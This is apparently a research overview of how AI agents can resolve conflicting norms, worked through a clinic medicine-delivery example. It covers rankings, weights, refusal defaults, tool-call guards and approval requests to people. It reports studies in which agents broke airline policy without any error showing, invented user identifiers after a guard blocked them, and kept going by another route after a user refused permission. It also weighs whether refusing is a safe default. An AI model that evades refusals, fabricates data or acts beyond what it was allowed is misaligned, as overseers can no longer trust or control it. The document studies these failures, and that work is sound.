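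Large weights can't reproduce a ranking when a plan can break a norm by any amount, however small. Suppose the planner measures lateness in hours and money in euros, and ranks lateness first. Each hour would need a weight so large that no saving could make up for any delay. But whatever the weight, a short enough delay adds a penalty of less than 1, so saving one euro outweighs it. At a weight of 3,600 per hour, the planner would accept a half-second delay to save a euro.

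No other way of scoring the plans works either. For every possible delay, a plan that costs nothing would need a better score than an equally late plan that costs one euro, which leaves a gap between the two scores. These gaps could not overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible delays. But a delay can be any real number, and there are more real numbers than fractions.

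A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the impossibility has no practical effect. They multiply the violation of each norm by a power of a number λ, with the highest power for the top norm. For the clinic, the score would be:

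λ⁴ · (violation of N2) + λ³ · (violation of N1) + λ² · (violation of N3) + λ · (violation of N4)

As λ grows, the score approaches the ranking. Suppose a disclosure counts as 1 and the planner measures N3 in euros over the limit. Plan A then scores λ³ and Plan B scores 120λ² + λ, so Plan B beats Plan A only when λ exceeds about 120. If the courier charged 320,000 euros, λ would have to exceed about 319,800. Nobody knows in advance how large λ must be, so Penlington and colleagues' algorithms keep raising it during the search.

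### Packing the ranking into one number

A strict ranking can also be too sensitive. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of two plans that break a pair of norms by (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first plan ranks higher because it breaks the top norm by 0.001 less, even though it breaks the other norm by fifty times as much.

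Uncertainty can cause the same problem with yes-or-no norms. Suppose the pharmacy has a 98.1% chance of delivering by 20:00 and the courier has a 98.0% chance. A planner that first minimises the chance of breaking N2 would choose Plan A and disclose the record to reduce that chance by 0.1 percentage points.

Halder and colleagues still prefer rankings to weights for driverless cars. They argue that good weights vary between traffic situations, that people easily misread them, and that quantities such as metres and seconds often need rescaling first. They also note that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. If three plans break two norms by (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6), no pair of weights gives the third plan the lowest weighted sum. But a strict ranking wouldn't select it either, since one of the other two plans fully satisfies the top norm.

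They remedy oversensitivity by sorting each norm's violations into numbered intervals. Interval 0 means full compliance, and the last interval has no upper end. The planner joins the interval numbers in binary, starting with the top norm's, to form a single whole number that an ordinary solver can minimise. Comparing two such numbers gives the same answer as comparing the intervals norm by norm.

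For the clinic, suppose N2 has three intervals: up to 30 minutes late, between 30 minutes and three hours late, and more than three hours late. N3 also has three: up to 100 euros over the limit, between 100 and 1,000 euros over, and more than 1,000 euros over. N1 and N4 remain yes-or-no. Plan D's driver, who would arrive at 20:10, is back at work.

| Plan | N2 | N1 | N3 | N4 | Binary | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
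| A: outside pharmacy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 00 1 00 0 | 8 |
| B: courier for 320 euros | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 00 0 10 1 | 5 |
| C: wait until morning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 0 00 0 | 48 |
| D: driver at 20:10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 01 0 00 0 | 16 |

Plan B has the lowest number, as the ranking requires.

Intervals can change which plan is chosen, because a lower norm decides between two plans that fall into the same interval on a higher norm, even if the other plan would have won under the exact ranking. In 10,000 random test problems with eight ranked requirements each, Halder and colleagues found that the extra violation this caused shrank as they added intervals. They treated the exact ranking as the right answer, although they used intervals partly because that ranking is oversensitive.

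They then tested the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 ranked requirements. The car's physical limits and avoiding collisions ranked highest, and keeping to a schedule ranked lowest. In one scenario, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when another driver cut in. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The preemptive method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. When it did find one, it took 4.9 seconds and the results were nearly identical to the planner's.

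That failure rate is little evidence against the preemptive method in general, because the plan found at one level always satisfies the constraints for the next, so a solution exists at every level. Halder and colleagues' version searched by random sampling and discarded every sample that broke a constraint, so it found no solution in about half of the scenarios. An exact solver would not have this problem with the clinic's four norms.

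Their planner runs only after an ordinary planner has failed to satisfy every requirement. Because its manoeuvres break rules by design, they say a safety operator or an automated verification system should approve each one first. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The minimum-violation search had no such step between finding a conflict and breaking a norm. The paper describes the approval step but does not test it.

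### Norms that nobody has ranked

All these methods need a complete ranking, which an organisation may not have. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a format that doesn't require one, which they developed at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a partial priority order, so some pairs of rules can be left unranked. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. No outcome counts as infeasible, because a moving car has to do something even when every option is terrible.

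Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less. When the ranking is complete, this is the ordinary lexicographic comparison.

Suppose the clinic ranks N2 above N1 and N3, ranks N4 below both, and never compares N1 with N3. Plans A and B beat Plan C because they keep N2. But Plan A does worse than Plan B on N1 and better on N3, and no higher-ranked norm makes up for either plan's shortfall. The two plans are therefore incomparable, and the rulebook doesn't determine which to choose.

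Censi and colleagues' own example is a car with an obstacle ahead. It can squeeze past within its lane or cross the line to leave more room. Both options beat stopping, but they are incomparable until somebody ranks lane keeping against clearance. The paper proves that three kinds of edit never reverse a preference that the rulebook has already settled:

- adding a priority between rules that had none
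- merging equally ranked rules into a single score, for example with a weighted sum
- adding a new rule below all the others.

An organisation can therefore start with a short rulebook that everyone accepts and extend it for each country or branch. A new rule ranked near the top is riskier because it can overturn earlier preferences.

Censi and colleagues propose that regulation should set the priorities, ideally at national level and after public debate, and that developers should fill the gaps. They see these gaps as freedom over details "that we do not care about". In the clinic, however, the gap concerns whether to disclose a patient's record or spend 320 euros without approval. The rulebook would look the same whether people didn't care about that choice, had never considered it, or had debated it without agreeing. A developer filling the gap would need to know which was the case.

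### Ranking norms by where they come from

Three general precedence rules can fill some gaps. A norm from a higher authority beats one from a lower authority (*lex superior*), a later norm beats an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a more specific norm beats a more general one (*lex specialis*). Joyce's master's dissertation, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2020), illustrates the third with table manners. One norm forbids eating with your fingers, but a more specific norm requires it when you are served asparagus, so the second norm wins when there is asparagus.

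Joyce's method works with any of the three precedence rules. It draws each norm as a point and connects every pair that conflicts. It then colours the points so that norms of the same colour never conflict directly. Each colour's score is the number of conflicts its norms win under the chosen precedence rule, and the agent adopts the norms of the highest-scoring colour.

A later version *curtails* losing norms, so they still apply whenever the winning norm does not. For example, an employee who has to work from 09:00 to 17:00 and take lunch from 12:00 to 13:00 works except during lunch.

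Joyce tested the simpler versions on random conflicts among 16 norms. They kept more norms than dropping conflicting ones at random did, but random conflicts cannot show whether the precedence rules give sensible answers. Even a simple principle is easy to formalize incorrectly. Under *lex posterior*, the later norm should prevail, but the formula as printed gives the points to the earlier one.

The method would not help the clinic. Both of the clinic's minimal unsatisfiable subsets contain three norms, so no two norms conflict on their own. The drawing would have no connections, so the agent would adopt all four norms and still have no plan. A planner has to find those subsets before precedence rules can help resolve the conflict.

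The precedence rules can also disagree. Suppose N1 comes from a privacy law, and the clinic's finance department issued N3 last month. Ranking by authority puts N1 above N3, but ranking by recency reverses them. With N2 still first and N4 last, one rule leads to Plan B and the other to Plan A. The clinic would have to rank the precedence rules before ranking the norms.

### An aircraft with ranked principles

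Once an agent has a ranking, its designers can try to prove that the agent follows it. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues programmed an agent to control an unmanned aircraft. The agent normally uses plans that are assumed to be ethical. If no such plan is available, or one isn't working, it requests alternatives from a route planner, each with a list of the principles it might violate. The agent compares the alternatives by the most serious principle at risk, and then by how many are at risk. It ignores how badly a principle would be violated.

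In one scenario, the brakes on the agent's aircraft fail as it lines up on a runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a person, and going straight risks hitting a manned aircraft. The ranking puts manned aircraft first, then people, then airport equipment, then the agent's aircraft, so the agent turns left.

In a later paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) report that they can formally verify that such an agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof would still hold if the route planner did not know about the person on the right. The agent would then turn right, because that would seem to risk only the aircraft itself.

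The proof shows that the agent obeys its ranking, so it would also hold for a wrong ranking. The code printed in the earlier paper, for example, numbers the four principles for this scenario in the reverse order. Under the paper's definition, an aircraft using those numbers would fly straight on towards the manned aircraft. This is probably a slip in the listing, since the paper reports that the agent turns left.

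In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) later warned that asking stakeholders for their values does not guarantee that such a system is correct. They point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution.

### A courier for 320,000 euros

The main objection to a strict ranking is that it accepts any loss on a lower norm. Suppose the courier charges 320,000 euros instead of 320. Under the order N2, N1, N3, N4, the planner still chooses Plan B. In Halder and colleagues' method, Plan B's number rises only from 5 to 7, still below Plan A's 8. The last interval has no upper end, so no price could raise Plan B's number further.

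In a similar case from driving, one of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into oncoming traffic. Taken literally, this ranking would also make the car choose a deadly crash that is somebody else's fault over a scratch that is its own fault.

For some pairs of norms, such as privacy and avoiding late phone calls, people want no trade-offs. But a full ranking rules out trade-offs between every pair, and a manager who puts privacy above spending may have been thinking only of ordinary courier fees.

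One reply is to add thresholds. The clinic could split N3 into two norms, ranking a 2,000-euro limit above N1 and the old 200-euro limit below it. At 320 euros, Plan B breaks only the 200-euro limit, so the planner chooses it. At 320,000 euros, Plan B breaks both limits, so the planner chooses Plan A. Both choices are sensible, and the clinic needs no weights. It has still set a price on the patient's privacy, because the agent uses the courier at 2,000 euros and discloses the record at 2,001, but the manager can now see that price in the policy.

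The top norm needs a threshold as well. With N2 first, the agent would rather pay the 320,000 euros than let the driver in Plan D arrive ten minutes late. Halder and colleagues' intervals don't prevent this, because they keep even the smallest violation separate from full compliance. The clinic could count deliveries up to 15 minutes late as on time, and Plan D would then break no norm. But this just moves the deadline to 20:15, and the same problem arises with a driver who would arrive at 20:16.

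Ignoring small differences between plans, instead of moving the deadline, can leave the planner with no best plan. Suppose it prefers the cheaper of two plans if their arrival times are less than 15 minutes apart, and the earlier one otherwise. Three couriers offer to arrive on time for 300 euros, ten minutes late for 200, or twenty minutes late for 100. The second beats the first on price, the third beats the second on price, and the first beats the third on time, so the preferences form a cycle. Grouping arrival times into fixed intervals avoids such cycles.

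Norms can also share a level. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a planner that first tries to satisfy every rule and, if it can't, relaxes one level at a time, starting with the lowest. If two plans first fail at the same level, the one with the smaller largest violation at that level is better. Because only the largest violation counts, many small ones cannot outweigh a serious one.

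The clinic could put N1 and N3 on one level below N2. It would then need a common scale, for example one penalty point for a disclosure and one for every 1,000 euros over the spending limit. If Plan B costs 320 euros, it scores 0.12 and beats Plan A, which scores 1. If Plan B costs 320,000 euros, it scores 319.8 and loses. The choice switches at 1,200 euros, and that figure comes entirely from the scale. Somebody still has to compare privacy with money, but the clinic needs such comparisons only for norms that share a level.

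## Is refusing to act a safe default?

An agent that uses weights, measured violations or rankings still carries out a plan that breaks a norm. It could refuse the job instead. Then nobody needs to choose weights or a ranking, and the agent never knowingly takes an action that a norm forbids. The failure is also easy to see. If the clinic's agent declines the delivery, it reports this in a message, but if it discloses a record, the evening looks as if everything went well.

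Silent failures are common when nothing blocks an agent. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested agents in a simulated airline whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's written policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

### When doing nothing complies

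If every norm forbids some action by the agent, and the agent can always wait, then waiting satisfies them all. Any infeasible set of norms, including every minimal unsatisfiable subset, must contain at least one norm that waiting breaks, such as an obligation, a deadline or a goal, because otherwise the agent could satisfy the whole set by waiting. Both of the clinic's minimal unsatisfiable subsets contain such a norm, N2.

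The form of a formula doesn't show whether waiting breaks it. G(time > 20:00 → delivered) looks like a prohibition, but an agent that waits will break it at 20:01. A planner can test this by fixing every action to "wait" and checking each norm separately. In the clinic, N1, N3 and N4 pass and N2 fails. The test assumes that the agent can wait, which a moving car can't. Even when the law requires a driverless car to stop safely, the car has to drive to a suitable place first.

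When no plan satisfies every norm, refusing to act also breaks at least one, because refusing is itself one of the available plans. In the clinic, refusing is Plan C, which breaks N2 by twelve hours. Refusal can still look compliant if nobody has written down the obligation it breaks, as in Anand and colleagues' travel manual before they added the duty to book.

An agent that refuses by default therefore chooses one violation over the others. In the clinic, it acts as if the deadline ranked below the three prohibitions. But a planner with that ranking would still look for the least bad way to miss the deadline. If the driver from Plan D were available, the planner would send him, and the medicine would arrive at 20:10. An agent that refused would leave the patient waiting until 08:00. It might also break N5, the fallback norm that requires a phone call to the patient when the medicine is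 late, unless it made the call before stopping.

### Deny-overrides

Refusal is a familiar default in access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may use which files and programs. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes the traditional design, in which one component intercepts each request and another looks up the relevant policies and returns "grant" or "deny". If the policies conflict, a further rule determines which one prevails. One widely used rule, *deny-overrides*, refuses a request if any policy denies it.

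The rule is sensible when refusing a request leaves everything as it was. A file that stays closed tonight will still be there tomorrow, and the person who wanted it can ask for access. The rule would cause problems for the clinic's agent, though. N1 would deny the request to send the record, N3 would deny the payment and N4 would deny the call to the nurse. N2 would have no effect, because it doesn't grant or deny any particular request. The agent would end up with Plan C without anyone having compared the deadline with the other norms.

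In one of Baracaldo's examples, one policy forbids an agent to send emails, while another requires it to message an emergency contact if there is a risk of self-harm. Under deny-overrides, the agent would send nothing. Hospitals have a similar problem when an emergency doctor needs the chart of a patient who is normally in someone else's care. Some use a *break-the-glass* policy, which lets the treating doctor open the chart anyway. The hospital decides in advance when the exception applies, so the software doesn't have to weigh privacy against survival during the emergency.

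Access-control systems can also impose obligations, actions that somebody must complete before or after a request, sometimes within a time limit. According to Baracaldo, researchers look for obligations that users cannot fulfil because they lack the necessary permissions. The clinic has given its agent such an obligation, since the agent must deliver the medicine by 20:00 but is not permitted to take any action that would get it there.

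### Stopping halfway

Declining a job before the first step differs from stopping after a few steps. Suppose Plan A consists of three tool calls:

1. Cancel the clinic's own delivery for tomorrow morning, so that the patient doesn't receive the medicine twice.
2. Send the patient's record to the outside pharmacy.
3. Order the medicine from the pharmacy.

A guard that checks one call at a time allows the first call, because none of the four norms forbids it, and blocks the second. If the agent then stops, the patient is worse off than if the agent had never started.

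| Where the agent stops | Patient's record | Medicine arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Before call 1 | stays in the clinic | 08:00 |
| After call 1 | stays in the clinic | when somebody notices and rebooks |
| After call 3 | disclosed | by 20:00 |

A guard that checked the whole plan would have found the violation in call 2 before the agent cancelled anything. But such a guard needs a complete plan in advance, as Dantas and colleagues explain. Many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so a guard can check their actions only one by one, as the agent generates them. Of the 38 studies in their review, 15 use checks before execution and eight use checks during it. Most of the 15 require a finite, predefined workflow.

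MENTOR's test checks whether the agent could still finish the job while complying with its norms. A step-by-step guard that used this test would block the cancellation too, so the agent would decline the job instead of abandoning it halfway.

Neither kind of check helps when the facts change during execution. For example, the courier might raise his price after the agent has called the nurse. A planner can prepare for this by working out what would happen if the agent stopped after each step. If stopping at some point would be worse than never starting, the planner can try a different order. In Plan A, if the agent leaves the cancellation until last, the morning delivery stays in place if sending the record is blocked. The plan still isn't safe to interrupt at every step. If the manager approved the disclosure and the pharmacy then turned out to have no stock, the agent would have disclosed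 the record for nothing, so it should ask about stock first.

### What happens after a guard blocks an action

Most current guards do little more than refuse. Dantas and colleagues report that all but one of the enforcement systems they reviewed respond to a violation by blocking the action, aborting the task, or logging the violation and letting it happen. None of the systems revises part of the plan so that it satisfies the norms and still reaches the goal.

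The exception, Agent-C, replaces a single forbidden tool call with a compliant one. It uses an SMT solver to restrict what the language model can write as it generates the call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. This only works if there is a compliant call that moves the task forward, and there is none in the clinic.

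After an ordinary block, the language model chooses the next action, which may be worse than the blocked one. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a guard intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden actions of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in simulated customer service. In most settings, the models still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard stopped them from skipping authentication, they invented user identifiers, were blocked again and kept trying. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated the figures. They suggest that models make more mistakes after a blocked action because their training rarely includes one, and that these mistakes could grow with the square of the number of steps. No study in their review tested this explanation.

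Reddy and colleagues found that blocking actions can also raise the success rate. They wrote four *gates*, small programs that check a proposed tool call against the airline's database and either allow it or reject it with a reason. In five runs of each of 50 tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% without the gates to 42.0% with them. A second set of 15 runs per task gave almost the same improvement. For the stronger gpt-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

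The gates helped because the airline tasks have a correct outcome that the agent can still reach after a rejection. In one task, a customer misstates the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids, so the agent should refuse it. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

A conflict of norms is more like another of their tasks, in which the agent kept running into a gate and failed all five runs. An agent that receives a rejection learns only that one call was unacceptable, so trying another is reasonable. If no compliant plan exists, it can keep trying until it runs out of steps. A solver can prevent this because an "unsatisfiable" result rules out every plan in the query, so the guard can end the attempt at once.

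Some refusals were also mistakes. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls that five candidate gates blocked with the correct solutions to the tasks:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed | 161 | 0 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Basic-economy rules | 18 | 3 |
| Passenger number must not change | 9 | 0 |

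The agent should have made 63 of the 320 blocked calls. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, but removing any other gate raised it, even the passenger gate, which had blocked nothing wrongly. The software also lets a call through if a gate crashes. This avoids further mistaken refusals, but it means that the agent acts by default when the guard fails.

### Do language models stop without a guard?

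If a solver proves that no plan complies, a few lines of ordinary code can end the run, regardless of the language model's output. The model's behaviour matters when nobody has formalized the conflicting norms, or when the guard only checks calls individually. Models often detect that they can't satisfy every requirement but continue anyway.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, tested this with writing tasks. They wrote 100 basic instructions, such as a request for an email, and used GPT-4o to add detailed requirements and then contradictory ones. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. People checked and corrected the results. When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, the best of 18 models did well. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 87.3%, compared with about 49% for random guessing.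 (F1 combines missed conflicts and false alarms into one score.)

The models were much less likely to mention a conflict when they were simply given the task. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict itself and saying so in 9%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the only consequence of carrying on was an unsatisfactory piece of writing. Still, the gap suggests that a model's ability to find a conflict is weak evidence that it will stop.

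Agents that take actions show a similar tendency. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that operate apps by looking at screenshots and choosing where to tap or what to type. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as saving a file by clicking the delete button, and others contradicted the screen, such as clicking a red button when every button was blue. The correct response to either kind was to end the task and report failure. The test set had 1,800 feasible instructions and 1,696 conflicting ones, each tested on a single step.

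The models chose the right action for more than 70% of feasible instructions on average, but stopped correctly for fewer than 10% of conflicting ones. Telling them to check first whether the instruction made sense helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. Huang and colleagues also tested adding a stopping method called ConflictGuard to five open-weight models. The table shows the share of correct responses for three of the models.

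| Model | Feasible | Contradicts itself | Contradicts the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5, told to check | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to check | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, told to check | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

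ConflictGuard combines the instruction to check with a change to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. Huang and colleagues recorded how the activations differ between feasible and conflicting versions of the same instruction. When the activations for a new instruction resemble the conflicting pattern closely enough, ConflictGuard adds a second pattern that makes the model more likely to end the task. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

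Across the five open-weight models, ConflictGuard raised correct stopping from 6.91% to 58.63% but lowered success on feasible instructions from 75.77% to 73.15%. If a wrong stop and a wrong action are equally bad, ConflictGuard does more good than harm on these figures only if at least about one instruction in twenty contains a conflict. Where conflicts are rarer, a company might still accept the failed tasks if wrong actions delete files or send money.

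Success on feasible instructions falls much more when the method pushes the model to stop on every instruction without first looking for signs of a conflict. It fell from 70.8% to 46.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 76.8% to 29.2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for operating apps.

Stopping was hardest when the conflict appeared partway through a job. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 50 longer tasks where, for example, the agent had to reach the right page before it could see that an item was missing. It stopped correctly in 2% of them without help, 12% when told to check, and 36% with ConflictGuard. By the time an agent finds such a conflict, it may already have changed something, as the clinic's agent would have if it had cancelled the morning delivery.

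## What does handing the decision to a person achieve?

Instead of refusing, the agent can hand the decision to a person, who may know facts that the formulas leave out and may have the authority to grant an exception. But the agent writes the question, and the person may have only a few minutes to answer and may not know how the problem arose.

### What a useful request contains

Suppose it is 18:00 and the agent sends the clinic's manager the message "Approve 320 euros for a courier?" This is a poor request because it leaves out the call to the off-duty nurse, the other two plans and the reason for asking. In a useful request, the agent first explains that it cannot deliver by 20:00 without either disclosing the record or breaking the rules on spending and off-duty calls. It then lists every minimal correction set the planner has found and describes the consequences of each in ordinary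 words.

| Option | Norms broken | Consequences | Can the clinic undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: outside pharmacy | N1 | medicine by 20:00, but the pharmacy has the patient's record | no |
| B: courier | N3, N4 | medicine by 20:00, 120 euros over the limit, a call to a nurse on her evening off | the booking, until the courier leaves |
| C: wait | N2 | no dose tonight, medicine at 08:00 | only while A or B is still possible |

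*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone and give stronger warnings when it can't. The last column follows this suggestion.

The request also needs a deadline for the answer and a statement of what the agent will do if nobody replies.

Few current products show the person this much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews how agents ask for approval and finds that most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Some only ask whether to allow the action.

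### A travel planner that proposes changes

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a travel planner that negotiates when a request is impossible. The user describes a trip in English, and a language model writes code that encodes the requirements for Z3. On a benchmark of 1,000 feasible trips within the United States, the best version met every requirement for 93.9% of them.

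If no trip meets the requirements, the planner runs a loop:

1. Z3 returns an unsatisfiable core, for example that the first flight is invalid.
2. The language model looks for the cause. In the paper's example, it finds that there is no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford and searches for cities that can be reached.
3. It proposes a change, such as a different destination.
4. The user accepts, rejects, states a preference or proposes another change.
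5. After a rejection or a stated preference, the model makes a new proposal. Otherwise it edits the code and runs Z3 again, which returns either a plan or a new core.

Hao and colleagues tested the loop with GPT-4 on 39 impossible requests for international trips in Christmas week and 12 requests for US trips that they had altered to make them impossible. Of the Christmas requests, 27 had more than one cause. The users were simulated. One accepted every proposal. The others, five for the Christmas trips and four for the US trips, each rejected any proposal to change one particular thing, such as the budget or the destination, and gave that as the reason. A request counted as resolved if the loop changed it and delivered a feasible plan within a fixed number of rounds.

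| Version | Christmas trips | US trips |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Full system, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Model doesn't see the core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| No solver, one round of proposals | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The solver appears to matter most, although the version without it also had only one round in which to get the changes right.

A request counted as "resolved" if the system turned it from impossible to possible, even if the simulated user had to give up the city that was the reason for the trip. With 20 rounds, the user who accepted everything got a plan for 92.3% of the Christmas trips, while the one who would not change the budget got a plan for 61.5%. The loop usually reaches a feasible plan, but these figures don't measure whether a real traveller would want it.

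The loop also ends at the first workable proposal the user accepts. If the clinic's agent first suggested delivery in the morning and the manager agreed, she would never learn about the courier. Listing all three options at once avoids this.

### A repair can be consistent and still wrong

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a similar assistant for a modular production line. A knowledge base lists what each machine can do, and an SMT solver plans the production steps. When no plan exists, language models explain the conflict and propose a change to the knowledge base. The system applies the change only after the user approves it.

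The evaluation had 23 test cases, most of them questions about the machines or requests that a plan could meet. Five started out infeasible, but after changes they all ended with a workable plan in each of five repetitions. One needed two rounds of repair because a second conflict appeared only after the first repair.

In that case, the user wanted a product drilled and then moved to another station, but the request named a station the conveyor could not reach. When the assistant had to explain the conflict, it proposed the wrong repair in two of five runs. It changed the destination to the station where the product already was, so the solver dropped the transport step and returned a valid plan that did not move the product.

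A user who approved "change the station from 15 to 3" would have agreed to this without seeing any mention of transport. Vieira da Silva and colleagues did not test the system with real non-expert users, so nobody knows how many would have noticed. Showing the resulting plan along with the edit would at least give users a chance to notice.

### Explaining what each choice gives up

Another approach is to answer the person's questions instead of proposing changes. In *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025), the user looks at a sample plan and asks why it does not achieve some goal Q. The answer has the form "to satisfy Q you have to forgo A". For example, a scientist asks why a Mars rover's plan includes no picture of an icy area, and learns that the rover can't both take that picture and collect a certain rock sample. The scientist then decides which matters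 more.

Eifler tested such explanations with 100 crowdworkers in each of three planning domains. Those who received explanations were better at identifying trade-offs than those who didn't. The same kind of explanation could help the clinic's manager. If she asks why the agent can't both deliver tonight and keep the record in the clinic, it can reply that doing both would mean exceeding the spending limit and calling a nurse at home.

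The clinic example has only three ways to resolve its conflict, but realistic problems can have hundreds. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The task had 19 goals, each worth points, with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets. Nobody could compare 313 correction sets in that time, and only 19 participants found a plan with the highest possible score.

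About half of the participants could ask questions in their own words or pick from questions suggested by a language model. The suggestions were there because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions. Participants took 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from the suggestions. They mostly asked whether they could add more goals, perhaps because the model often suggested that question.

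This is evidence that suggestions steer what people ask, though not that they lead to worse decisions. The group's average score was 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5 for participants who chose from a fixed set of question types. However, participants could see from the points exactly what to aim for. The manager has no such scores for privacy and punctuality, so the agent's selection of options could influence her more. If the agent has to shorten the list, it should tell her how many options it left out and how it chose the ones it kept.

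### An answer can change the problem

Suppose the clinic uses the earlier weights of 5, 10, 3 and 3, under which the agent would disclose the record. The manager replies that she approves the 320 euros. N3 forbids only unapproved spending, so her reply changes the facts, and Plan B no longer breaks N3.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 5 | 6 | 10 | A |
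| After the reply | 5 | 3 | 10 | B |

The record now stays in the clinic. But Plan B still breaks N4, so the agent needs either a relaxation rule or a second answer before it can call the nurse. If the agent applies the weights without asking again, it uses the manager's answer about money to settle privacy and the nurse's evening off as well. The manager has not really decided those if the request didn't mention them.

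The manager could also waive N4 for tonight. That would be a relaxation, though one made by a person. She cannot remove the conflict over N1 as she removed the one over N3, because only the patient can give consent. If she chooses Plan A, she accepts a breach of N1.

A refusal is useful too. If the manager rules out disclosure, the planner can make N1 a hard constraint for the evening, so that no later plan includes sending the record. Otherwise, an agent may treat "no" as an objection to one particular action. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. A formula makes it easier to check whether the agent is respecting a limit, but only for the actions the formula covers. N1 bans sending the record but might not stop the agent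 from reading the diagnosis out over the phone.

### When nobody answers

Now suppose that the courier must be booked by 18:15 and the manager is in a meeting. The agent can decide just before the courier becomes unavailable, or it can keep waiting and lose Plan B. Either way, a rule has to choose the plan:

| Rule if nobody answers | Applied at 18:14 | Applied at 18:16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 5, 10, 3, 3 | A | A |
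| Ranking N2, N1, N3, N4 | B | A |
| Refusal | C | C |

The manager has chosen none of these outcomes. Under the ranking, waiting two more minutes leads to the disclosure of a medical record instead of a call to the nurse and an overspend of 120 euros. The clinic therefore still needs an automatic rule for when the manager doesn't reply, and must decide when that rule takes effect.

Existing systems do opposite things when the user doesn't respond. Hao and colleagues' travel planner goes ahead with its own proposal if the user gives no feedback. That is reasonable for a draft itinerary, which the traveller can still reject, but it would be a bad rule for disclosing a record.

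Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reverse for a coding agent. A classifier blocks risky actions, and the agent turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If there is no user to ask, the software ends the process, which for the clinic would amount to Plan C.

### Do people read the requests?

Even when someone answers, they may not have thought about the decision. The best evidence comes from permission prompts, in which an agent asks whether it may take an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts; the company's earlier figure was 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading them.

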